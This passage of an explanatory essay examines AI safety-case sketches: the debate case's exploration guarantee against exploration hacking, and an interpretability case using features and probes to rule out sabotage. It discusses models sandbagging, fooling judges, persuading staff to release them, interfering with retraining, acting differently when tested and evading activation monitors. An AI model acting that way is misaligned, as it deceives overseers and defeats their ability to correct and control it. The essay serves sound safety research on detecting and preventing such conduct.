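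| E5.2 | Exploration hacking is the main way to miss the equilibrium | Nothing | Blank |
| E5.3 | Exploration hacking has not happened | Several early ideas | Named methods that do not yet work |
| E4.3 | The protocol gives nearly the same answers as M | A forthcoming proof | Promise since kept, under assumptions |
| E5.5 | Small inaccuracies do not change M's answers | Nothing | Blank |
| E6.1 | Human judges' systematic errors are small | A proposal for trial debates | Usable method, not yet run |

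Of the two blank nodes, E5.2 is more serious because it affects safety, whereas E5.5 concerns stability, which affects only how useful the agent is. The authors call the claim above E5.2 "mostly a hunch", and they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a poor local equilibrium. They also mention gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own training process to manipulate that process, but they set this aside on the assumption that the agent isn't capable enough to do it.

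E5.1 is weaker than it may look in the diagram. The theorem shows that a computer can solve a simpler class of games quickly, but a debate in ordinary language has far too many possible moves to list. The sketch also raises the concern that a model may know some things only from long experience, as a good researcher knows which ideas are promising, and that turning such knowledge into step-by-step arguments could require enormous debates. Jacob Pfau, one of the sketch's authors, discussed the same problem in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), a talk he gave shortly before the sketch was published. He explained that there are proofs that training converges efficiently when the problem has a simple bowl-like shape, but the training of current models usually doesn't have that shape. Ideally, he said, theory would identify training methods that do not end up near exploration-hacking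 policies, but he described the field as "pretty far from such results".

E6.1 affects the value of the exploration guarantee. If human judges consistently favour certain wrong answers, a model that explores fully will find those answers and learn to give them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and expect obtaining good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case. They also describe a weakness in prover-estimator debate that better judges would not fix. A debater could define the same term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who saw only one of them would not notice.

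A commenter on the forum version doubted that the company could maintain the restrictions in claim 4, since the debaters might persuade someone to let them out. The respondent for UK AISI agreed that claim 4 was the weakest part of the sketch, and added that the agent might also interfere with its own retraining inside the datacentre. The team had spent less time on claim 4 because they hoped eventually to replace it with an argument for higher-stakes uses. The calculation also counts only wrong answers as harmful, so it would miss an agent that gives correct answers but discloses information it should not. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can do this while being honest and keeping to the task.

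### Why the authors prefer this gap

Buhl and colleagues prefer looking for missed reward to looking directly for scheming, because scheming is hard to define and a detector needs a definition of what it should find. Exploration is easier to specify because the game has a known scoring rule and the question is whether the model could have scored substantially more. If the scoring rule can be trusted, the developer doesn't need to know what the model wants or why it might hold back. Buhl and colleagues think their early ideas are more likely to succeed on this kind of problem. They also hope the same methods could help in high-stakes uses, where a few mistakes could be disastrous before the model can be retrained.

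Despite this preference, the team writes in UK AISI's forum version that it strongly expects an exploration guarantee to require new "whitebox" techniques, which examine the inside of the model. The sketch replaces the question of whether a model is scheming with one about reward, but answering that question may still require interpretability.

The paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers will need much better ones before they can rely on it. In the forum version, the team goes further and says it is not confident "that the holes can be patched". After proving their theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged that the full sketch still "has a lot more holes to fill".

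Another commenter on the forum version argued that the safety case moves most of the difficulty of alignment into the exploration guarantee. Suppose a model knows a password that a judge could check but that trial and error would never find, and stating it would earn a high reward. A guarantee that covered such cases would have to show that the model reveals everything it knows that humans can verify. The commenter considered getting a model to do that almost the same problem as aligning it, but thought that handling some cases of exploration hacking, at some levels of capability, was "very doable".

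The disagreement is largely about how much the guarantee has to cover. A developer could show that the model explored at least as well as a weaker, trusted model. That is a more realistic goal, but it would miss any strategy that only the stronger model could find, and a superhuman agent would be best placed to hide those strategies. The theorem's standard is stricter because it counts every policy open to the debaters, including those that nobody would find by chance.

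The same commenter raised the more ordinary problem that debaters will probably keep improving as long as training continues, so a developer needs to know how close to the equilibrium is close enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer this in principle with a theorem that specifies how small α must be. In the example above, it had to be below eight millionths of a point, and each further level of subclaims would make the requirement four times stricter. No one has shown how to measure missed reward that precisely in a large model.

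A precise definition helps researchers tell whether a proposed method has worked, but it does not make the problem easier to solve. Factoring a large number, for example, is a precisely defined problem, and the obfuscated argument about primes works because neither debater can do it.

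## Exploration metrics and what they can show

An exploration metric is a measurement that a developer offers as a sign of how fully a model explored during training. Engineers already track a few such metrics to notice when training has stalled, but the exploration guarantee in the debate safety case requires much more than detecting stalls.

### What a flat reward curve leaves open

If a model tries a winning strategy with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it never tries the strategy in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million and the training run has 100,000 attempts, that chance is about 90%. In that case, training has no example of the strategy to reinforce, and the reward curve flattens even though the model has never tried it.

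| Attempts in training | Chance of never trying a one-in-a-million strategy | Chance of never trying a one-in-a-billion strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 3,000,000 | 5% | 99.7% |

A developer can also use the formula in reverse. If a strategy has not appeared in *n* attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, or 0.00003 for 100,000 attempts. This puts an upper bound on how often the model uses the strategy, but not on how much reward the strategy would bring. The developer also has to be able to recognise the strategy, which may not be possible if a superhuman debater uses arguments that no human has thought of.

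Reward curves are even harder to interpret in prover-estimator debate, because Bob, the estimator, loses whatever Alice, the prover, gains. Their combined reward therefore stays constant throughout training. Alice's reward may level off because both debaters are playing as well as they can, or because both have stopped trying certain kinds of argument. It may also rise because Bob has got worse.

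### Entropy and pass@k

Policy entropy, *H* = −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*), measures how widely a model spreads its choices, where π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. It is zero if the model always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. Very low entropy is a warning sign. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) explains that one common training method compares several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If all the attempts are identical, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

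High entropy is much less informative. A model that picks evenly among 1,000 options has an entropy of 9.966 bits. If it never picks the best option and picks evenly among the other 999, its entropy only falls to 9.964 bits. Much of the variety in a language model's output is also just wording, so a debater could have high entropy while making one weak objection in a thousand ways. Some developers reward the model for high entropy, but Brown, Kirch and colleagues point out in a 2026 post that a model could get this reward by adding random text to the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

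Another common metric is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. This gap is useful to an engineer because it shows that the model can already do something training could make it do more often.

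For a one-in-a-million strategy, however, pass@1,000 is only about 0.1%. All the attempts come from the same model, so if the model avoids a strategy, it does so in every attempt. Measuring pass@*k* also requires a reliable way to recognise success. Success is easy to recognise when a maths problem has a known answer, but developers use debate for questions whose answers they cannot check.

### Cannot and will not

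Reward curves, entropy and pass@*k* all record what a model did. If a debater never raises a certain objection, these metrics cannot show whether it failed to find the objection or found it and withheld it. More training might help a debater that hasn't found the objection, but might do nothing for one that is deliberately withholding it.

Jang and colleagues suggest two signs that a model has an ability it isn't using. One is that it uses the ability when the prompt changes slightly but keeps its meaning. The other is that it uses the ability after a small change to its weights. They offer both as heuristics and invite better ones. Either sign can show that a model doesn't do something it could do. Failing to find them is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have tried the wrong prompts or weight changes.

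A model may also miss reward without lacking or hiding any ability. In the same post, Brown and colleagues divide the process by which reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour into five steps:

1. Training includes situations where the behaviour would occur.
2. The model sometimes does something else in those situations.
3. Doing something else changes the reward.
4. The training algorithm turns that change into an update to the model.
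5. The update carries over to other situations.

If any step fails, the behaviour can persist. Exploration metrics mostly concern step 2, but the other steps can fail through ordinary engineering problems. For example, many training algorithms limit how much one batch of attempts can change the model, so a rare success may have little effect even if it earns a large reward.

### Six proposals

Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas for obtaining an exploration guarantee, in a sentence or so each.

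| Proposal | What it would measure | Does it need interpretability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration predictor | How much reward the model would gain by exploring further | Possibly |
| Best-of-*n* sampling | How much reward a trusted model can find by trying many times | No |
| Heuristic explanations | Whether training stopped because it reached equilibrium or because exploration failed | Yes |
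| Susceptibilities | Whether some new training data would raise reward sharply | Yes |
| Model organisms | How well countermeasures work on models built to hold back | No, though the countermeasures may |
| Further training of the opponent | How much reward a better opponent could take from a fixed debater | No |

### Predicting the returns to exploration

An exploration predictor is a model that estimates how much more reward another model could earn by exploring further. A developer might train one on records of many training runs to forecast, from an early stage of a run, how much the model later gained from new strategies. The developer would then apply it to the debate-trained model and hope for a forecast close to zero. Buhl and colleagues do not specify the predictor's inputs. It could use transcripts alone or activations as well, and using activations would make it an interpretability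 method.

The records would contain only strategies that some model eventually found, so if every run missed the same strategy, the predictor would learn to expect no reward from it. The predictor also needs examples of models that were holding back, or it may treat a deliberate plateau as an ordinary one.

Precision is also a problem. In the earlier example from the debate theorem, missed reward had to be below about eight millionths of a point to keep the guaranteed error rate under 1%. A predictor with a typical error of a hundredth of a point would be over 1,000 times too coarse for that guarantee, though it could still catch large failures. The debate sketch reports no experiment with such a predictor.

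### Best-of-*n* sampling from a trusted model

In best-of-*n* sampling, a model produces *n* answers and a scorer keeps the best one. Buhl and colleagues propose doing this with a trusted model, such as an older, weaker one that the developer believes is not scheming. The developer would measure how much reward can be found through extra attempts, then use that to estimate how much a newer model should have found with extra training.

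If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and *F*(*r*) is the probability that a single answer earns *r* or less, the expected reward of the best answer is

E[best of *n*] = ∫₀¹ (1 − *F*(*r*)^*n*) d*r*

If an answer can only win or lose, and wins with probability *q*, this becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, the same formula as pass@*k*. Suppose the trusted model has a 1% chance of winning each debate against a fixed opponent. With 100 attempts at each debate, it would win at least once in about 63% of them. If the newly trained model wins only 40% of the same debates, it appears to have missed at least 0.23 points per debate. This assumes that training can teach the new model what the trusted model finds through repeated attempts.

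Suppose instead that the newer model wins 70%. It has done better than the trusted model, but it might have been capable of winning 95%. An exploration guarantee needs an upper limit on the reward missed, which best-of-*n* sampling can't provide because it only gives a lower limit on the reward available.

The method also makes the judge's errors more likely to matter. If a judge wrongly gives top marks to one bad answer in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 bad answers has about a 63% chance of containing at least one with top marks. Some of the apparent reward from further exploration would then come from the judge's errors.

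### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, hopes to estimate what a neural network will do without relying on samples of its behaviour. Its proposed "heuristic explanations" would describe a network's structure in a formal language, and an algorithm would use them to calculate properties of the network's output, such as the probability of a catastrophic action.

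The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that by random sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. A researcher who uses the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million inputs in total.

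Most interpretability research tries to give people a partial understanding of a network. A heuristic explanation only has to be usable by an algorithm, so it could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read. The centre conjectures that every network has an explanation that would let an algorithm match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. This explanation would be no longer than the network's list of weights, up to a constant factor. In a more practical version, a second process would build the explanation while the network trained, using about as much computation as the training. The centre expects the algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to use.

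*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves part of this for a simple type of network with random weights. Its algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and works out how each layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which is encouraging for finding one-in-a-million strategies.

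These networks were untrained, however, and for trained networks the statistics that the algorithm leaves out may be the important ones. In 2025 the centre reported substantial progress, but not a solution, on a network with one hidden layer, where only the final set of weights had been trained. A debating language model is far more complicated. Buhl and colleagues also don't explain how to use estimates of a network's average output to judge why its training stopped.

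An explanation might also leave out the behaviour that matters. In the discussion around *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a critic argues that a network's scheming may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so a process that looks for the causes of good performance could miss it. Someone who had recently rejoined the centre replied in 2026 that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier, but did not promise that the critic would find them comforting. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

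### Susceptibilities

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Researchers have used it to define susceptibilities, which measure how strongly a property of a trained model would respond to a small change in its training data. Buhl and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues that applies susceptibilities to small language models.

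To estimate one, a researcher makes many small random changes to the trained weights, keeping mostly to changes that fit the training data well. For each changed version *w*, the researcher measures the property of interest, here the reward *R*(*w*). The researcher also measures Δ*L*(*w*), which is how much worse the version does on the new data than on the old. If *h* is the share of new data in the mix, then

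change in average reward per unit of *h* = −*c* × Cov(*R*, Δ*L*)

Here *c* is a positive constant that depends on how far the weights can vary, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If model versions that fit the new data better also earn more reward, the covariance is negative and adding the data should increase reward. The researcher learns this without retraining.

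Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. If a few examples of some argument would make a debater much stronger, the debater may have been close to using that argument and avoided it. This would not prove intent, because a debater that had never come across the argument might also learn it quickly. An exploration guarantee needs to account for the missed reward in either case.

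The calculation covers only small changes to the weights, so it could miss a strategy that requires large ones. Someone also has to supply the new data. Human experts could write it for known arguments, but for an argument that only the model can think of, the developer would first need a way to find the data. Buhl and colleagues hope the structure of the weights will help with that.

### Model organisms and the evidence so far

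Researchers could use model organisms of exploration hacking to test countermeasures. If a technique restored full performance in every model organism, a developer who used it in training could argue that exploration hacking was unlikely to have survived. That argument holds only if the model organisms resemble models that learn to hold back on their own, which is uncertain.

In April 2026, Jang and colleagues reported that models built to under-explore can resist reinforcement learning, and that simple checks detected the ones they had built so far.

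Earlier evidence is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (Redwood Research, 2025) describes experiments on models that performed poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on examples of good work usually restored the hidden ability, even when the examples came from a different kind of task. Reinforcement learning also restored it, but more slowly than if one success had made the model stop hiding its other abilities. Greenblatt doubts that these models understood that they were underperforming, so a model that underperforms for its own purposes might respond differently.

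In their experimental companion post, Brown and colleagues then measured how quickly training restored the performance of debaters that were underperforming on one topic. Weaker judges slowed the recovery in a simplified one-round debate. Even with a perfect judge, the debater was still improving when training ended, so a developer who had stopped there would have underestimated its ability. Longer debates also slowed recovery in a second experiment, where two copies of a model trained against each other.

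In that second experiment, the debaters were bad at underperforming. The judges often noticed and penalised them, yet the behaviour persisted. The team traced this mainly to step 5 in their list. Learning on other topics had stopped carrying over to the affected one, and only about 14% of the training questions were on that topic. When the team raised the share to half, both topics recovered at the same rate. An exploration metric could have missed the problem, because the debaters were trying better answers and earning reward for them. Brown and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions, and say their explanation may not be the best one.

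### Further training of the opponent

The sixth proposal is the closest to the debate theorem's definition of missed reward. The developer freezes Alice's policy and continues training Bob against her. If Alice's reward then falls, Bob has found a better way to play, so the debate had not reached equilibrium. If her reward holds steady, Buhl and colleagues count that as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

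The test gives more direct evidence about Bob than about Alice, because only Bob can change. This is useful because Bob's effort is harder to verify than Alice's. However, if Bob was avoiding some objections before, he may keep avoiding them during the extra training, in which case Alice's reward will not change. The test is more convincing if the new Bob is a different model or learns from human-written objections.

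Bob may also fail to improve because training works badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with prover-estimator debate and found that the models settled into poor strategies. Some strategies exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others led to debates that conveyed no useful information. Alice's reward could then stay steady even though a better Bob was possible.

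Even if Bob were perfectly trained, Alice's average reward would be hard to measure precisely. Suppose rewards vary between debates with a standard deviation of half a point. Measuring her average reward to within 0.001 points then takes about a million debates, which might be feasible. The 1% guarantee requires a more precise measurement, which would take about 16 billion debates. A method like Wu and colleagues' could help if researchers can extend it to trained language models.

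### Forcing a model to explore

Greenblatt's notes are mostly about making a model explore. He proposes four main countermeasures:

- Before reinforcement learning, train the model to imitate high-quality human work, so that it has to start from at least that level.
- Where people cannot write whole examples, have them correct or rate individual steps.
- Train several different models together on the best attempts that any of them makes.
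- Add random disturbances to the model's internals, which could make precise avoidance difficult. This hadn't helped in earlier experiments, but Greenblatt thinks it might be made to work.

He recommends training debaters intensively on flaws that people have planted in an argument or already know about. A debater that avoids useful objections would then have to miss flaws that the developer can check. The developer can therefore measure the share of planted flaws that the debater reports, but this measurement covers only flaws that humans can find or create.

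Greenblatt hopes that the effect would spread. If a debater keeps quiet about a planted flaw because it wrongly believes that only it could have found the flaw, training will correct it. The correction might make the debater hold back less in general and try other strategies it had been avoiding, which training can also reinforce. To keep holding back, several models training together would all have to avoid exactly the same things and agree on a new limit whenever training moved the old one. The password experiments gave only weak support for this kind of spread.

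These countermeasures can also serve as tests. If performance rises sharply when a developer applies one, the model may have been holding back. Redwood Research also suggests comparing models of different sizes, since performance that improves with size and then drops would be suspicious. Another test is to describe the same task once as safety research and once as work on making AI more capable. If the model performs much worse under one description, something irrelevant to the task is affecting its work.

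Shlegeris and Stastny, in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, are highly uncertain how hard it is to prevent models from deliberately underperforming. They expect it to be easy in some areas and see little hope in others, but think that careful use of countermeasures would reduce the risk substantially. Their view gives developers a good reason to use countermeasures, but it doesn't establish a numerical limit on how much reward a model misses.

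### Searching for what the model left out

*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) proposes searching directly for inputs that bring out hidden behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well on one input but would behave badly on a related one, and information about this is in some sense present inside the model. Such a search would start from the first input and find the second.

In debate, the search would look for a counterargument that would have changed the winner of a finished game. This might need a lot of computation, so the developer could run the search occasionally and train the debaters on what it found. The number of decisive counterarguments found could serve as an exploration metric. Finding none would be reassuring only if the method was known to find such counterarguments when they existed.

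The three researchers expect the search to need access to the model's internals. The developer could check a result without that access by giving the model the new input and reading its answer. The researchers wrote in January 2025 that "None of these approaches work yet", though they considered several areas of interpretability promising.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for methods that edit a prompt to bring out a chosen behaviour or internal feature while keeping the text fluent. The researchers also improved an existing search method, which then did well at combining elicitation with fluency. Finding an input that triggers a chosen target is still easier than finding a behaviour that nobody has identified.

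A less encouraging result for methods that use internals comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026), which tested whether AI agents could predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Predicting the effect of a given change is a different task from finding a harmful change, but a search guided by internals would benefit from such predictions.

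A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* objected that, with enough effort, an attacker can find an input that makes almost any language model say almost anything. A bad context might therefore show only that the model can be manipulated. Someone replied that this was a real problem, but that a model an attacker can push into bad behaviour differs meaningfully from one likely to behave badly by itself. In debate, the developer could partly avoid the problem by counting only counterarguments that convince the judge, but this works only if the judge is hard to fool.

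### Full exploration against a faulty reward

Every proposal measures missed reward by the judge's scores, so none avoids the problem of judges who favour certain wrong answers. The formula for the chance of missing a strategy also applies to a trick that fools the judge, because the model may or may not try it. A model that would try the trick on average once in a million attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it in 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance in three million.

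*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which a model trained against an AI judge learned to fool it into giving undeserved rewards. Adding an opponent that argued against the model reduced the problem. But debate does not always make up for a weak judge. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained on maths questions, with no instruction to underperform, learned to exploit weaker judges with false criticisms. Adding more rounds of debate made their answers less accurate.

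Suppose a judge consistently rewards the wrong answer on 2% of questions. A debater that earns every available reward will give the wrong answer on all of them. In a run of 500 actions, it would take about 10 bad actions, half the number that sabotage required in the earlier example. Retraining the debater during use with the same judge would not correct these errors.

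## Reading a model's internals to rule out sabotage

Buhl and colleagues preferred looking for missed reward to looking for scheming. In a sketch he wrote for Anthropic in November 2024, Roger Grosse took the more direct approach of looking for scheming itself. In it, a hypothetical developer inspects a model's activations to show that the model is not planning sabotage. The developer also uses steering to check that the model isn't behaving well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

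Anthropic's safety policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous their abilities might be. The model in the sketch has reached level 4, which Anthropic had not yet defined when the sketch was written. Its developer can no longer rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or that it could deceive the people testing it. The developer therefore cannot make an inability argument, and good test results prove little because the model might have sabotaged the tests.

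Grosse asks readers to treat all the evidence in the sketch as hypothetical and based on an optimistic view of how the experiments would turn out, so every evidence node is promissory. He assigns no probabilities to the steps, and he writes that none of the document's three sketches fully deals with the risk.

### The claims and their imagined support

The case has to rule out several kinds of sabotage. A model that a company uses widely could do damage over many conversations, for example by putting subtle security flaws into code or summarising experiments misleadingly. It could hide its abilities or motives until after release. If the company uses it to grade tests or monitor other systems, it could also cover for an unsafe model, possibly a newer version of itself.

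Grosse makes two main claims. The first, C1.1, is that the model cannot sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without setting off an alarm connected to its internal features. The second, C1.2, is that the developer would notice if the model changed its apparent abilities or motives depending on whether it was being tested.

| Premise | Label | Imagined evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer can find the features that signal harm | S1.1, S1.2 | A search through all the features of a sparse autoencoder |
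| Seriously harmful reasoning triggers those features | C1.1.1 | Tests on model organisms |
| No important feature is missing | V1.2 | Experiments on how few examples can plant a hidden behaviour |
| Features keep their meaning in long sessions | None | None; Grosse lists this as a limitation |
| The model has not learned to avoid the features | M1.3 | A policy of never using them in training |
| Steering can convince the model that nobody is monitoring it | M1.2, V1.3 | Tests of features related to truth |

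C1.1 depends on the first five premises. If any of them fails, the absence of an alarm no longer shows that the model is harmless. C1.2 depends mainly on the last premise. The developer also tests the method on deliberately flawed models (V1.1 and V1.4), and Grosse treats those tests as the final safeguard for the whole case.

### Finding features that almost never fire

The imaginary developer trains a sparse autoencoder on every layer of the model and lists concepts relevant to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model, which the developer considers too limited to deceive anyone, labels the features. The developer also instructs or steers the main model to misbehave and notes which features become active.

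People then examine the candidate features. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, can fire in harmless conversations, so the system only points them out to the user and keeps a record if the user agrees. When a feature of high concern fires, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, the system ends the session. If features of high concern fire more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

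This withdrawal rule is practical only if high-concern features almost never fire in ordinary use, and that makes them hard to find. A sparse autoencoder learns a feature from inputs that activate it, and the labelling model needs examples of those inputs too. The developer has to get the examples from somewhere other than normal conversations:

- It could study an earlier version of the model, from before safety training, and hope that the features carry over.
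- It could have the model read transcripts of harmful behaviour that someone else wrote, although reading about a plan may not activate the same features as making one.
- It could tell the model to do harm, but a model safe enough to release should refuse the worst instructions.
- It could steer the model into misbehaving, which may produce activations that never occur naturally.

Each option needs a side-claim that the same features would fire if the model began planning harm of its own accord.

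Fiction can also trigger false alarms. Grosse expects a feature for harmful intent to fire when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. A developer could try a rule that ends the session only if the harmful-intent feature is active and features for fictional characters are not. But some of the features that Anthropic later linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labels such as "Fantasy / fiction". If a model processes a suspicious test scenario as a kind of story, the exception for fiction could prevent the rule from ending the session during the tests meant to check it.

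A rule that allows only a few alarms also requires a very accurate detector. Suppose the model handles five million harmless sessions and the developer will accept five false alarms, or one per million sessions. The table shows the detector's sensitivity, the share of harmful sessions it would catch, assuming that its scores for harmful and harmless sessions follow separate bell curves of equal width.

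| AUROC | Sensitivity with 1% false alarms | Sensitivity with one false alarm in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 6% | 0.003% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 35% |

Real scores will not follow these curves exactly, but a detector with a near-perfect AUROC could still miss most harmful sessions under the withdrawal rule.

Grosse notes that supervised probes could replace sparse autoencoder features. Early probes for strategic deception had reported success rates of 95 to 99% in laboratory tests. A probe that caught 95% of harmful sessions and flagged 1% of harmless ones would raise 50,000 false alarms in five million sessions. That could be acceptable for choosing which sessions to examine more closely, but not for deciding when to withdraw a model.

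Evidence since 2024 has made probes look like the better practical choice. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he was "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. The disadvantage for Grosse's purpose is that somebody has to choose the concept a probe should detect and supply labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder might, in principle, reveal a dangerous concept that nobody had thought of.

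### Harmful reasoning that triggers nothing

Grosse's C1.1.1 covers only concerning reasoning that happens consistently enough to cause a bad outcome, so the detector does not have to flag every harmful thought. This helps the developer, because sabotage that takes many steps gives the detector many chances to notice it. If sabotage takes 20 steps and the detector has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance that it misses them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

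That calculation treats the misses as independent. If the model represents its plan in a form that the detector can't read, the detector will miss all 20 steps for the same reason.

This could happen if the harm lies in how features combine. A model might have separate features for a known security flaw, for writing code and for keeping a change small, each harmless on its own. Grosse acknowledges that whether a feature is concerning may depend on its circuit, the group of connected features that together carry out a computation. In that case, he would replace some of the feature-based methods with circuit-based ones.

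A model may also do damage without representing it as damage. If it has concluded that leaking a confidential file would protect the public, a detector for malicious intent may find nothing. The developer could also monitor features for secrecy or rule-breaking, but these would activate more often in harmless sessions, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports how well four individual features tracked a real model's conduct. Over the course of training, these features had become more active on honeypot prompts, which are staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Researchers collected ten responses to each of 100 such prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted good or bad conduct better than chance, but only weakly.

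These features related to recognising fake or fictional situations, not to harmful intent, so the result does not test C1.1 directly. Steering showed that at least one of them influenced the model's behaviour, but that feature was still a poor predictor of what the model would do in any one case. A developer who finds a feature with a plausible label and a real effect on behaviour may therefore still be far from having a reliable warning of sabotage.

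### Features the autoencoder never learned

The developer in the sketch tries to rule out missing features with experiments on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in a particular context. The experiments measure two numbers. One is *N*, the number of training examples needed to plant a backdoor reliably. The other is *k*, the number of repetitions an autoencoder needs in order to learn a feature. The developer then trains the autoencoder on a share *f* of the model's own training data that is large enough to satisfy

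*f* × *N* ≥ *k*

with some margin for chance.

Suppose planting the backdoor takes *N* = 1,000 examples and the autoencoder needs *k* = 100 of them to learn the feature. A random 10% of the training data contains 100 of the examples on average, so it falls short nearly half the time. A random 13% contains at least 100 with a probability of about 99.8%. But if 50 examples are enough to plant the backdoor, even the full training set may contain too few for the autoencoder to learn the feature. Grosse accepts that this might be the case, or that the autoencoder might need to be too large to be practical.

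Extending the argument from backdoors to other flaws depends on the claim that a deliberately designed backdoor requires fewer examples than a flaw that arises naturally. This seems reasonable for flaws learned from pretraining text. It is less clear for reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts supply the examples and a single strategy can be rewarded many times. The developer would need a similar count of examples for that stage.

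AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects more broadly that researchers can compress a model considerably by identifying its core features, but the compressed description loses the rare cases, which matter most for safety and performance. It argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases.

V1.2 responds sensibly to this objection by using the rarest dangerous behaviour to decide how much data the autoencoder needs. However, an autoencoder has a limited number of features and is trained to reconstruct activations accurately overall. A feature that would be useful 100 times in trillions of words barely improves that accuracy. The developer would therefore have to measure *k* at close to full scale, since a small experiment could make rare features look easier to learn than they are.

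### Features that change their meaning

During a long session, a model takes in new information and may start to represent things differently. Grosse worries that it could then reason strategically in a way that the learned features don't detect. An alarm based on those features would be least reliable in long, autonomous tasks, where a model also has the most opportunity to do harm.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured a related change between stages of training. They took 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, the model is told in one prompt that it is talking to a real user and in the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activations as a direction for test awareness and used it as a probe.

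In two sizes of Olmo, an open model with published training checkpoints, the direction existed before any instruction training. During the first stage of that training, it turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one. It then stayed within about 4 degrees through the later stages. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so the old and new directions were still clearly related. But a developer who had built a detector on the earliest version would have needed to recheck or rebuild it.

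The result also depends on where in the prompt researchers read the activations. When Heidari and colleagues read a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model at the last word of the prompt, their probe could tell tests from real use in the earliest layers but fell to roughly chance in later ones. When they averaged the activations over the whole prompt, the probe also worked in the middle layers. In all six models, the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. This shows that the information is present, but that level of accuracy would be far too weak for an alarm.

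None of these results concerns a session that lasts for days, but they suggest that a developer would have to validate its features on the finished model and in sessions as long as those people will actually run. For long tasks, that means producing many long examples of harmful behaviour, which is expensive.

### Keeping the features out of training

If training penalised a model whenever a deception feature fired, the model might stop deceiving people, or it might learn to deceive them without activating the feature. Grosse's developer therefore never uses the learned features in training (M1.3). Grosse argues that, without this training signal, a model would need abilities well beyond what he considers plausible at this level to learn to disguise its activations.

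Grosse also recognises that, if training on the features turned out to make models safer, a developer following the policy would be giving up a useful method in order to protect its evidence. He suggests that a weaker commitment might be enough, though he does not work out what it would be.

Developers can also train against a detector unintentionally. Suppose a detector misses 20% of harmful models, and a flawed training process produces a harmful model every time. The developer retrains whenever the detector flags a model. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions goes undetected is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The developer has then selected a model that does not trigger the detector's features, even though those features were never part of the training objective.

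Monitoring during training makes this a practical concern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning. Such monitoring is compatible with M1.3 if it only informs the developer's assessment. But if engineers change the training tasks because of what they see, the detector has some influence on the next model. A safety case that relied on M1.3 would need to record these changes and reserve some detectors that nobody consults during training.

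### Making the model believe nobody is watching

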